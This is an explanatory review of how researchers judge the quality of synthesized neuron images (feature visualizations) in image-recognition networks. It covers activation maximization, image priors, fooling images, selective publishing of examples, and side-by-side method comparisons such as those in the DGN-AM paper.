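# How researchers judge the quality of synthesized neuron images

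## What a synthesized neuron image is and why its quality has no agreed measure

A synthesized neuron image, usually called a feature visualization, is a picture that a program generates to show what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. Researchers use these pictures alongside real photographs to study how such networks work inside. Researchers have published synthesized images since at least 2009 but have not agreed on how to measure their quality.

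An image-recognition network passes the colour values of an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. Each layer is made up of units. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, which is one filter's responses across the whole image. For each image, a unit outputs a number called its activation, and a higher number means a stronger response. In the last layer of a classifier, each unit stands for one class. Much of the research uses networks trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so these networks have 1,000 output units with labels such as "candle" or "ostrich". Units in earlier layers have no such labels, so researchers have to find out what they respond to.

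Researchers can study a unit without synthesis by running a large set of photographs through the network and keeping the natural examples, the photographs that activate the unit most. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) gave three reasons to synthesize images as well. The researcher may not know which photographs the network was trained on. Even a large dataset may lack the most revealing images. A photograph also shows many things at once, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, the researcher can't tell whether the grass contributed. They argued that if an image built from random pixels also contains grass, the researcher can be more confident that the grass matters. This inference holds only if nothing else in the procedure adds grass.

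### Activation maximization

The standard procedure is activation maximization, which researchers usually credit to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. The program starts from an image of random pixels, runs it through the network and reads off the unit's activation. It then uses backpropagation, the calculation that also serves to train networks, to find out how a small change in each pixel would change that activation. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the cycle a few hundred times. The network itself stays fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update in its barest form, where x is the image, a(x) the activation and η the size of the step:

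x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The procedure climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so the final image can depend on the starting image, the step size and the number of steps.

Followed without any restriction, the update tends to produce something close to coloured static. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is any rule or trained model that pushes the image towards looking like a natural photograph. In its simplest form the prior is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural, and a number λ sets how much the penalty counts:

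x* = argmax over x of ( a(x) − λR(x) )

In words, x* is the image for which the activation minus the weighted penalty is largest.

To see what λ does, suppose there are only two candidate images. A noise image has activation 50 and penalty 40, and a recognizable image has activation 30 and penalty 5.

| λ | Noise image, 50 − 40λ | Recognizable image, 30 − 5λ | Image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | noise |
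| 0.5 | 30 | 27.5 | noise |
| about 0.57 | 27.1 | 27.1 | tie |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | recognizable |

The ranking switches where 50 − 40λ equals 30 − 5λ, at λ = 20/35. Only the researcher's setting has changed, since the unit responds to both images as before. Raising λ indefinitely doesn't help either. A flat grey image with activation 2 and penalty 0 scores higher than the recognizable image once λ passes 5.6, although it shows almost nothing about the unit.

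Researchers face the same choice in real studies. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, weighted the other term instead. They multiplied the network's part of the score by a constant C, so that a small C gives a smoother, more regular image, and scaled all the terms to similar sizes so that one value of C would work for most purposes. Nguyen and colleagues searched at random over λ, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They argued that the true goal was an image that people can interpret.

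### Families of image prior

Researchers wrote the earliest priors by hand, as penalties and rules. Mahendran and Vedaldi limited the brightness of pixels, penalized differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels at each step (jitter). Others blurred the image as it developed.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, instead changed the image from which activation maximization starts. Their program groups similar photographs of a class into clusters, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and starts from that blurred average. A "bell pepper" unit then yields one image of a red pepper and another of green peppers on the plant, whereas earlier methods mixed the colours in a single image.

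*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad patches and high frequencies for fine grain. The program adjusts these waves instead of adjusting pixels directly, a method called Fourier parameterization, and gives the low frequencies extra weight. It also applies random shifts, rotations and similar changes to keep from settling on a pattern that small changes would disrupt.

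A stronger prior is a second network. The method of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, called DGN-AM, uses a generator that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had trained for a separate paper to turn a list of numbers, the code, into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. The program adjusts only the code, so every image it can reach is one that the generator can draw:

y* = argmax over y of ( a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ )

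Here y is the code and G(y) is the picture the generator makes from it. They set λ to only 0.005, because the generator now does most of what the penalty did before.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues again treated images as sums of waves. They found that on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the 2017 method produced images with far more fine grain than photographs have. Their method, MACO, removes the weight λ from the formula. It fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phase, which determines where the crests fall. They chose phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects more by the phase of the waves than by their strength.

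*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also drops the aim of maximizing the activation. It records how real reference photographs distribute activations within several layers of the network, then adjusts the image until the activations it produces have a similar distribution. Repeating a motif twenty times would raise the activation under the older methods, but in *VITAL* it creates a mismatch unless the photographs repeat the motif too.

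The most recent methods use diffusion models, which are trained to turn noise into pictures that look like photographs. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce a picture that activates the chosen units. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that a prompt leaves out whatever words cannot describe, and they steer the diffusion model with the activation itself.

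Zhou and colleagues also define the balance between activation and naturalness exactly. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural photographs. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to p while its average activation reaches a target m. The solution weights each image in proportion to p(x)·exp(βa(x)), where m determines β. The most probable image under this distribution is the x* of the earlier formula, with −log p(x) as the penalty and 1/β as λ. The derivation gives the best compromise for a given m, but someone still has to choose m.

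Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both object that with a stronger prior, such as a trained generator, one cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. The DGN-AM experiments were an attempt to settle this question by testing networks trained on altered photographs.

### Why activation cannot serve as the score

Activation is an unreliable quality score because an image can produce a high activation without looking like anything people recognize. It is still the obvious candidate, since the program already computes it and is designed to raise it. The main evidence against it comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images that a network classified with near-certainty. Most of these "fooling images" looked to people like static or abstract patterns.

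They used evolutionary algorithms, which alter images at random and keep an alteration when it raises the network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, a network that reads handwritten digits was at least 99.99 per cent confident in images that resemble no digit. An ImageNet network was harder to fool when the algorithm altered pixels separately. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59 per cent, though images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent. When the algorithm evolved regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88.11 per cent within 5,000 rounds, about the level of real photographs. Gradient ascent, the method behind activation maximization, also reached 99.99 per cent with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a penalty made those images more recognizable and slightly lowered the confidence.

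Averaging over several networks did not remove the problem. The team scored each image by the average confidence of three networks with different designs, and after 4,000 rounds the algorithm still had images that scored 90 per cent or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Their leading explanation is that training a classifier sets boundaries between classes, and the region on the "starfish" side of a boundary can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can score very highly while lying far from any photograph, because it needs only features that set the class apart, such as the blue of water and the orange of the animal.

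These experiments covered only output units, and they measured confidence, which depends on the scores of all classes, not just the target. They still show that a higher output does not always mean a better picture. A recognizable picture can also fail to get its target class as the network's top label. Some images that multifaceted feature visualization produced for the "grocery store" unit show recognizable rows of produce, but the network labelled one of them "custard apple" and another "fig", each with more confidence than "grocery store".

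DGN-AM uses a strong prior, a generator that excludes static altogether, yet Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a unit's activation and the recognizability of its image. They mention this in one sentence of their methods section, without giving a coefficient or explaining there how they judged recognizability, so it is weak evidence on its own. A later quantitative result, which compares settings of one method rather than units, also suggests that activation is a poor guide to quality. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another on a vision transformer. When they took out the random cropping and then the added noise, the activation of the output units rose from 5.05 to 11.7, while the images moved further from real photographs on both of the computed scores they used.

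### Four qualities that come apart

Researchers have no agreed measure of quality partly because a "good" image can mean several things. An image is recognizable if a viewer can say what it shows, and realistic if it resembles a natural photograph in colour, texture and overall structure. It is faithful if it shows what the unit responds to rather than what the image prior adds. It is informative if seeing it helps a viewer predict how the unit responds to other images.

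Early visualizations of the "ostrich" unit often contained several ostrich heads without bodies, in unnatural colours. Such an image is recognizable and not realistic.

Suppose a generator has learned from its training photographs that lawn mowers stand on grass. It may draw a convincing lawn for a unit that responds only to the mower. The picture is realistic, but the lawn is unfaithful to what the unit responds to, and a viewer cannot tell this from the picture.

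A noise-like image made without any prior is faithful in the sense that only the network shaped it, but nobody can say what it shows. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of faithfulness is worth having. Mahendran and Vedaldi see little interest in how a network behaves outside the set of natural images, since people apply it to natural images, so on their view a prior removes a distraction. Fel and colleagues grant that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to expose a spurious feature, meaning something the network relies on that has no proper connection with the class. On that view, a prior can hide the fault the researcher was looking for.

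The elephant images in the DGN-AM paper show how an image can be recognizable without being informative. The synthesized images for the "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" units are almost indistinguishable, as are the photographs that activate those units most. A viewer who sees one of the synthesized images can immediately recognize an elephant and would expect the unit to respond to elephants rather than buses. But the image gives little help in predicting which of two elephant photographs the unit responds to more strongly. How informative an image is therefore depends on what the viewer has to predict.

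Researchers define "faithful" and "interpretable" differently. Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful when its average activation is high and interpretable when it stays close to natural photographs. Their "interpretable" is therefore closer in meaning to "realistic", and the fooling images would count as faithful under their definition. Readers can compare claims that a method is more interpretable or more faithful across papers only after checking what each paper measured.

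### The case that no rigorous measure exists

Inversion, a related task, has a natural measure of quality. The program tries to rebuild an image from the numbers that a network computed for a particular photograph, and researchers can measure how far the rebuilt image's numbers are from the photograph's numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this but still remarked that it is not obvious how to assess visualizations quantitatively. Activation maximization has no such target, because a hidden unit has no correct image to compare the result with.

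In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", and that the same problem makes it nearly impossible to assess generative models by numbers. They argued that researchers should keep improving the visual quality of the images even though people have to judge the results subjectively.

They cite *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) for the comparison with generative models. A generative model learns the distribution of a set of images and can produce new ones. The usual score for it is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to real images it was not trained on. Theis and colleagues show that for images with many pixels, this score is largely independent of how good the model's pictures look.

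Their first case is a model that simply stores its training photographs and plays them back. Its pictures look perfect, and its log-likelihood on unseen photographs is very poor. For the converse, take an excellent model p and a model q that produces only white noise, and mix them so that 99 per cent of the pictures come from q:

log( 0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x) ) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The mixture loses at most log 100, or about 4.61, from its score on any image. Even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the scores of different models can differ by thousands, so this loss is small by comparison. The mixture's score stays almost excellent even though 99 of every 100 pictures are noise. If q produces stored photographs instead of noise, the score is just as high and nearly all the pictures look real.

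The Parzen window estimate, a common substitute for log-likelihood, did even worse. It builds an approximate distribution from a model's sample pictures and scores that instead of the model itself. On handwritten digits, a crude model made by clustering scored higher (313) than samples from the true distribution (243).

These results support the DGN-AM position in part, because they show that a good likelihood score can be no guide to how a model's images look, and that attractive images can be no guide to how good the model is. Likelihood was not available for DGN-AM in any case, because its generator does not assign probabilities to images. But Theis and colleagues concluded only that success on one criterion does not carry over to another. The noise mixture, for example, would still classify images well, because the good component accounts for nearly all of the probability assigned to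 any real photograph. They recommended evaluating a model directly on the application it is meant for, and did not argue that evaluation is close to impossible.

Applied to neuron images, that advice weakens the claim that nothing can be measured rigorously. The images are used to help people understand a unit, so researchers can at least test whether people who have seen an image predict the unit's responses better than people who have not. Later researchers ran such tests, while others worked on scores that a computer can calculate.

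## Judging by eye and choosing which images to publish

The simplest way to judge a synthesized image is to look at it. Researchers who introduce a method synthesize images for some units, describe what they see, often compare the images with the units' natural examples, and publish a selection so that readers can look too. Researchers still work this way. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualize units inside a diffusion model and judge the results by eye because, like the DGN-AM team ten years earlier, they know of no accepted measure of human interpretability.

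Visual inspection is good evidence for some claims. For example, one recognizable image is enough to prove that a method can produce one. Inspection can also reveal things that nobody had thought to measure. Nguyen and colleagues visualized the same units repeatedly while a network was training. The images for the "swimming trunks" unit first showed people against a blue ocean, then gradually changed to show the garment itself at around 300,000 training steps.

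*"I know it when I see it"* (Offert, 2017) discusses a similar finding by Gabriel Goh, who applied the DGN-AM technique to Yahoo's pornography classifier. Goh synthesized images for both ends of its scale, and the least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and other pastoral scenery. He concluded that Yahoo had most likely used such landscapes as its examples of harmless pictures. This is plausible, but the images alone can't confirm it, and Yahoo released the network without its training data.

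Inspection is weaker evidence for claims about how often something happens or how one quantity varies with another. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, on 10 per cent, 25 per cent and all of ImageNet. The networks' accuracies on new photographs were 20.2, 31.5 and 57.4 per cent, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues found the images from the first two networks recognizable but worse than those from the third, and took this as evidence that image quality correlates with accuracy. However, they compared only three networks, and they do not describe hiding from the judges which network produced each image.

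### Where choices by eye enter

A published image is the end of a chain of choices, and its authors can make any of them by eye.

Researchers usually choose the settings by eye before they choose the images. The DGN-AM team compared four generators and searched separately for the settings that gave the best-looking images from each. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) are unusually open about the same practice in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They study groups of units instead of single ones. Their program records a layer's responses to a million photographs, finds a few directions that account for much of the variation, and synthesizes a series of images along each direction. A viewer then tries to say what changes along the series, such as the angle of an edge. The researchers tried two ways of spacing the images and chose between them by "perceived interpretability",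 because they had no metric.

Researchers also choose which layer to use. The four DGN-AM generators take their codes from different layers of a network. Codes from two of the earlier layers typically produced the same fragment many times, while codes from two later layers produced more coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues judged the sixth layer best and used it for the rest of the paper. Researchers can also choose a layer for reasons unrelated to how the images look. Szokalski and Modrzejewski picked theirs because other researchers had already linked it to objects and trained a tool for analysing it.

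The choice of unit or class can change a reader's impression as much as the choice of method. In the DGN-AM experiments, some output units gave a whole object in a standard view, while the dog units often gave patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues connected the difference to the share of training photographs that show a standard view. For five classes whose synthesized images lacked such a view, the shares were school bus (2 per cent), tabby cat (3), Irish terrier (4), hartebeest (6) and cup (18). For five classes whose images had one, they were joystick (19), lipstick (29), table lamp (31), beacon (39) and brambling, a small bird (49). Cup and joystick are a point apart, so the share can't be the whole explanation. The paper's opening figure includes all five classes from the second list, and a reader who saw only that figure would think better of the method than one who saw the dogs.

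The random starting point can also produce a picture that has nothing to do with the unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski first have the diffusion model generate a picture from random noise while they boost the unit, a technique called steering, and then optimize from that picture instead of from random pixels. In one such starting picture they noticed a shape like a house. The same shape appeared for unrelated units when they reused the same noise, so it came from the noise, not the unit. If they had published only that picture, the house would have looked like something the unit responds to.

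Finally, researchers choose which images to print. Dey and colleagues synthesized 32 images along each direction and printed "the most informative 6" to keep the figure readable. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's captions describe the visualizations as "selected", and the dataset images printed for comparison are also "selected". When authors select both sets, some of the resemblance between them comes from the selection. The DGN-AM team printed no images from one experiment, in which they tried to distinguish the near-identical elephant units by maximizing the class probability instead of the activation. They report that this produced distinctive patterns.

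Choosing good settings improves the method, because the settings apply to every unit. The only risk is that they suit the units used for tuning better than the rest. Choosing which units or starting points to show in a figure changes only what readers learn about the method.

### What selection hides

A paper on a hypothetical network with 1,000 units might print 12 good images without explaining how its authors chose them. At least 12 units gave a good image, so the success rate is at least 1.2 per cent, but it could be as high as 100 per cent if the paper had no room for the other 988. Printing 24 good images would raise the minimum only to 2.4 per cent.

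A random sample is far more informative. Suppose the authors draw 120 images at random and 84 are recognizable. The estimated success rate is 84/120, or 70 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 120) ≈ 0.08

The true rate therefore probably lies between about 62 and 78 per cent.

Even if none of the 120 images fails, the failure rate may be above zero. With a failure rate of f, a sample of 120 contains no failures with probability (1 − f)^120. This probability falls to 5 per cent when f is about 2.5 per cent, so the failure rate is probably below 2.5 per cent. In a network of 1,000 units, as many as 25 could still fail. A fault that affects 1 per cent of units will be missing from about three in ten samples of this size.

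Publishing only the best of several runs from different starting points also inflates the apparent success rate. If each run independently has probability p of giving a recognizable image, the best of k runs for a unit is recognizable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate of a single run | Best of 4 runs | Best of 9 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 30% | 76% | 96% |
| 70% | 99% | almost 100% |

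Picking the best of nine runs makes methods look better than they are and hides most of the difference between one that works three times in ten and one that works seven times in ten. In practice, the inflation is smaller than in the table because some units are harder than others, so repeated runs for one unit tend to succeed or fail together.

All of these figures depend on someone deciding which images count as recognizable. If the authors decide, using a random sample keeps them from selecting the images, but the figures still depend on their judgement.

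### Remedies and their limits

Nguyen and colleagues included a figure in their supplement with 120 randomly chosen visualizations of output units "for a better and fair evaluation". The figure includes failures such as the dogs, so readers can estimate a success rate, although the caption gives no count of successes or failures. To compare their method with earlier ones, they used the classes shown in the earlier papers.

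The sample of 120 images still reflects the team's earlier choices, since they had already tuned the settings by eye. It also covers only the output units of CaffeNet, the same network the team used to train the generator, and they found that quality tended to drop on networks with other designs. A reader can therefore generalize from the sample to CaffeNet's other output units, but not to hidden units or other networks.

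Authors can also show the two ends of a ranking. Another DGN-AM figure covers the 15 classes that CaffeNet classifies most accurately and the 15 it classifies least accurately, with four images per class from different starting points. The team judged the images in both groups equally good. They suggest that accuracy is low for some classes because the network confuses near-identical ones, such as "tiger cat" and "tiger", not because it has learned them badly.

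Under this procedure, the authors cannot choose the classes. But they found that accuracy and image quality do not go together here, so the figure rules out one suspected cause of bad images without showing how bad the worst images are. To show that, they would have to rank the images by quality, for instance using viewers' ratings, and print the worst.

A complete catalogue removes the need to choose which units to show. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published one as an appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and OpenAI put a larger one online under the name Microscope. Readers can look up any unit and see whether a published example is typical. The images still depend on the settings and starting points that the catalogue's makers chose, and anyone who quotes only a few striking entries is selecting again. Few people will read a catalogue from end to end. Dey and colleagues needed about two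 minutes to interpret each series of images, and at that pace 1,000 units would take about 33 hours.

Newer networks have so many parts to examine that some selection is unavoidable, and authors can at least state the rule. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders. A transcoder is an added network that imitates one step of the model's computation by means of a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each of their transcoders has 49,152 features. They ran 100,000 prompts through the model, gave every feature a score and kept the top 256, about half a per cent. The score at a given step of image generation is

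score = Z × √q

and a feature's final score is its highest over the steps. Z measures how far the feature's strongest response stands above its average response, in standard deviations. The second factor, q, is the fraction of prompts for which the feature is among the 128 most active. Suppose one feature has Z = 40 but ranks that high for only 1 prompt in 10,000, and another has Z = 10 and does so for 4 prompts in 100. The first scores 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 and the second 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the rule prefers the less extreme but more common feature.

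Mazur and colleagues illustrate their features with the prompts and generated pictures that activate them most, rather than with activation maximization, but they face the same selection problem. Their selection rule has the advantage that it can turn up disappointing results, which an author choosing by eye could easily leave out. In an early layer that processes the prompt, nearly every feature they visualized matched an identifiable category of words or meanings. In a late layer, the overwhelming majority did not, and most responded to formatting markers such as the one that ends the prompt.

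The rule also favours features with sharp and fairly frequent responses, so the share of readable features among the 256 is weak evidence about the other 48,896. For the printed figures, the authors picked "representative" features from the 256 and gave no further rule for choosing them.

### The four case studies in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*

Szokalski and Modrzejewski give no rule for selecting images, although their main claim needs one. They compare ordinary channels of one layer in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with features of a sparse autoencoder. This added network re-expresses the layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, whereas an ordinary channel often mixes several.

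The paper presents two channels and two autoencoder features in detail. Channel 25 produced a mixture of animal eyes, noses, paws and fur. Channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at one step of the generation process and noise at two others. Autoencoder feature 9984 produced diagonal strokes throughout, and feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of three steps. The authors conclude from these and other examples that the autoencoder "dramatically improved interpretability".

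They call the two channels "representative" but do not explain how they chose any of the four. They tuned their method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, and they give those 60 units as the scope of the study in their list of limitations. Of the four, only channel 25 is in that range, and three of the four additional features in the appendix are also outside it. So they must have looked at other units, but they do not report how many they saw or how many gave nothing recognizable. They write that "many" autoencoder features produce clear images but give no number.

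The researchers also tuned the method by eye, adjusting one group of settings at a time and keeping a change when the images looked better. After the first round, they continued with only the six channels and six features whose starting pictures looked most promising. Adding noise to the image during optimization helped some units and harmed others, so in later comparisons they ran each unit with and without noise and reported the better version.

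The authors published their code, random seeds and large grids of the intermediate images, and they describe the steps at which the four units gave poor results, so a reader can retrace much of their work. Their evidence shows that the method can draw a coherent image for some autoencoder features. But two chosen features and two chosen channels can't support the claim that such features are generally easier to interpret than channels, because that is a claim about rates. The authors report that an image takes about a minute to optimize, so a random draw of 50 channels and 50 features would have added only a few hours of computing, plus the time to look at the results.

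### Objections to relying on intuition

Random sampling would not satisfy critics who object to judging images by eye. Offert argues that people treat a visual impression as direct access to the network, although the image is already an interpretation produced by two technical steps. The first reduces a high-dimensional space to a picture. The second, the image prior, expresses the network's state in terms of natural images. He advises researchers to show many images rather than let a single one stand for an internal state.

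He also cites a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that searching for meaningful features does not necessarily produce more meaningful visualizations than searching for arbitrary ones. If that holds for synthesized images, a recognizable picture is weak evidence that the chosen unit is special. Authors would need a control, such as images for random combinations of units, and could not substitute more images of the same unit.

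Dey and colleagues warn that viewers are more likely to notice a change they were already looking for. In the first two layers of the InceptionV1 network, they looked for seven image properties derived from an earlier manual study and found all seven among the 16 directions from their preferred technique. To guard against reading too much into the images, they also tested artificial filters whose three varying properties they had set themselves. People still had to interpret these images, but a wrong interpretation could be detected because the properties were known. One technique recovered all three properties, another recovered two, and two more recovered none.

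In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe the same bias in research on attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that influenced a network's decision. They write that much of the earlier work relied on "potentially cherry-picked" examples, and that researchers praised a map when it highlighted what a person would have looked at. But the network may have used something else. If a map looks wrong, a person can't tell by eye whether the map is inaccurate or the network relied on the wrong part of the photograph.

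Their best example is Guided Backpropagation, a method that drew crisp outlines of objects. For years, these outlines seemed to show that the classifier had located the objects. Other researchers then ran a control experiment, replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The outlines remained clearly visible even when little of the trained network was left, so the method was working largely as an edge detector. Attribution maps like these are not synthesized images, but the researchers who made them had also relied on how convincing they looked.

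Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too heavily on building intuition from individual examples, which risks, and has in some cases caused, "illusory progress". They want researchers to state hypotheses that evidence could refute. The caption "This unit detects cats" under a picture of a cat is hard to refute because it does not specify how the unit should respond to any other image. "This unit responds more strongly to most photographs of cats than to any photograph of a dog" is specific enough to be refuted.

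*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard and finds that methods which intervene on a network meet it better, although their hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a properly falsifiable claim for finding faults in a network needs a stable unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. A captioned image does not provide predictable effects or clear criteria.

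An undated essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems traces the problem to how researchers develop their methods. The program adjusts the image until the activation is high, while the researchers adjust the program until the images look intelligible. The essay compares this with a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Psychologists now often register their analysis in advance to prevent this, but that isn't customary in feature visualization. The essay concludes that these images can't test whether units learn features that people can understand, because the researchers discarded the procedures that gave unintelligible images.

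One autoencoder feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski illustrates the concern. With weak constraints, the image for feature 14 had a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. With stronger constraints, it showed clear cables, and the dataset images that activate the feature also contain cable-like structures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski infer that the stronger constraints freed the program from a poor local peak. They may well be right, and the dataset images independently support their reading. But they reached it after comparing many settings and had not predicted what the feature would show.

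### The case for striking examples

Most of these critics accept that somebody has to look at the images first. The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems calls exploratory research a necessary first step, especially when nobody can yet form a clear hypothesis. According to the essay, a tuned visualization shows the most intelligible part of what a unit does, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole. In slides for a 2021 tutorial, Morcos called intuition critical for understanding and criticized only unverified intuition. A striking example can be better for exploration than a typical one. For example, an image of pastoral scenery raises a question about a pornography filter that 120 random images might not.

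*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that loose analysis guided by intuition has a good record. One of its examples is that studies of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, led to many improvements in model design. This argument supports exploration in general more than it supports publishing selected images. An engineer can test a hunch about attention by measuring whether the new model performs better, but an author who publishes attractive images has no comparable check.

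A paper can report both exploration and testing if it keeps the two separate. Mazur and colleagues report inspecting roughly 2,000 features and building about 150 diagrams of how features influence one another. They kept a diagram when it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. In ten of the tests, they changed the activation of chosen features while the model generated a picture. Annotators then compared pictures made with and without the change, without knowing which was which, and chose from a fixed list of answers. Five of these experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well beyond chance, and the other five had only one each.

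## Side-by-side comparison with published images

Authors who introduce a method usually claim that its images are better than earlier ones. Readers can't judge this claim from a random sample of the new images alone, so authors print their images beside those of a baseline, the earlier or simpler method they want to improve on.

### The main comparison in the DGN-AM paper

Nguyen and colleagues included a side-by-side figure in the supplement to the DGN-AM paper, with images from five earlier papers. The oldest, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), raised the score of a class while penalizing large pixel values. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) also blurred the image as it developed and removed faint pixels. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Donglai Wei and colleagues,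 2015) pushed small patches of the image towards the colours of patches from real photographs. The other two are Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper and the multifaceted paper.

In the caption, the DGN-AM team write that the classes "were not cherry-picked to showcase our best images". They chose from the classes shown in the earlier papers. With a free choice, they could have filled the figure with table lamps and lipsticks, which their method draws well, and left out the dogs. Their rule left the choice mostly to the earlier authors, who could not have known which classes would suit DGN-AM and probably printed classes that suited their own methods. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, show "several classes" without explaining how they chose them. Any bias from the rule therefore probably favours the baselines.

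However, the rule still lets the team choose among the eligible classes. If the earlier papers had 12 usable classes and the figure had room for nine, the team could have chosen from 220 different sets. They don't say whether they used every available class.

They also don't give the number of runs per class, so they may have chosen among random starting points. Simonyan and colleagues always started from an image of zeros, so they had no such choice. It is unclear how much the choice matters. Mucsányi and colleagues write that the results depend heavily on the initial image, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that different random starts often lead to similar images. Both can be true of different units. In the multifaceted experiments, one hidden unit produced the same yellow dog whether the program started from an average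 of photocopier photographs or of truck photographs, while the "restaurant" unit produced dining rooms from some starts and plates of food from others.

The images also come from different networks, so two "ostrich" images in the figure may show different units. Simonyan and colleagues trained their own network, which was narrower than AlexNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi used AlexNet and two other networks, one of which has many more layers. Yosinski and colleagues trained a near-copy of AlexNet, and the multifaceted paper reused its weights. The DGN-AM team used CaffeNet by default, which is another near-copy of AlexNet with different weights.

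This matters especially for DGN-AM, because the comparison probably shows it on CaffeNet, the network that suits its generator best. The earlier researchers also chose their own networks, so DGN-AM's advantage may be small, but readers can't measure it from the figure.

The 2019 survey, by three of the DGN-AM authors, reprints a modified version of the figure with a new caption, in which they describe all the synthesized images as visualizations of CaffeNet units. If the Simonyan images are copies of the published ones, this description is wrong, because the published images came from a different network. Someone who read only the survey would think the methods were compared on the same network.

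Image size can also differ. Yosinski and colleagues and the DGN-AM team synthesized images 227 pixels wide, while one method in the multifaceted paper enlarges its canvas from 227 to 327 pixels as it runs. Printing images small improves the apparent quality of a method whose main fault is fine grain, but does little for one that draws three ostrich heads and no body. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width averages each block of 16 pixels into one. If the grain varies independently from pixel to pixel, its contrast falls to 1/√16, or a quarter, while the overall colours and shapes hardly change.

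### Who gives the verdict

The DGN-AM team call the comparison "a subjective judgement" in the caption and add that "readers can decide for themselves". Their own opinion is that DGN-AM produces recognizable images with more natural colours and more realistic global structure.

Inviting readers to judge is fair because they see the same printed images as the authors. However, readers see those images with the methods identified and the authors' verdict underneath, and they don't see the images the authors left out.

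The authors are also not neutral, since Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune co-wrote two of the five earlier papers as well as the new one. They knew those two methods well and had little reason to make them look bad, but they were still judging their own work. Authors in this field have often ranked themselves first. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, had already said they believed their images were the most interpretable so far for large networks of this kind.

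Nguyen and colleagues drop the caption's caution in their conclusion, where they write that DGN-AM produces the "most realistic-looking, and thus interpretable" images to date. Readers can check the realism against the figure, but it doesn't follow that the images are interpretable, because a realistic image need not be informative. In the survey, they still call the judgement subjective but no longer invite readers to make their own.

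### Three other designs

Another figure in the DGN-AM paper avoids the problem of different networks by showing hidden units from all eight layers of the same trained network that the multifaceted paper used. For each unit, the upper two images come from the multifaceted method and the lower two from DGN-AM. Image size is proportional to the region of the input that units in each layer respond to, so it differs between layers but not between methods.

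Because both methods are applied to the same unit in the same network, readers can attribute differences between the images to the methods. The team reports that the two methods often agree about what a unit detects, and that DGN-AM gives more realistic colour and texture but does worse on the faces of humans and other animals. The caption lists four units, in three layers, with this weakness, and the main text lists three. Because the team names the units, readers can compare each failure with the baseline's image. This makes the figure more credible than the main comparison, in which the team acknowledges no weaknesses in DGN-AM.

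The comparison's weakness is that the DGN-AM team don't explain how they chose the units. They may have taken the units from a figure in the multifaceted paper, where the caption describes the images as "hand picked" to show diverse units. That figure has four images per unit, so they would also have had to choose two of the four.

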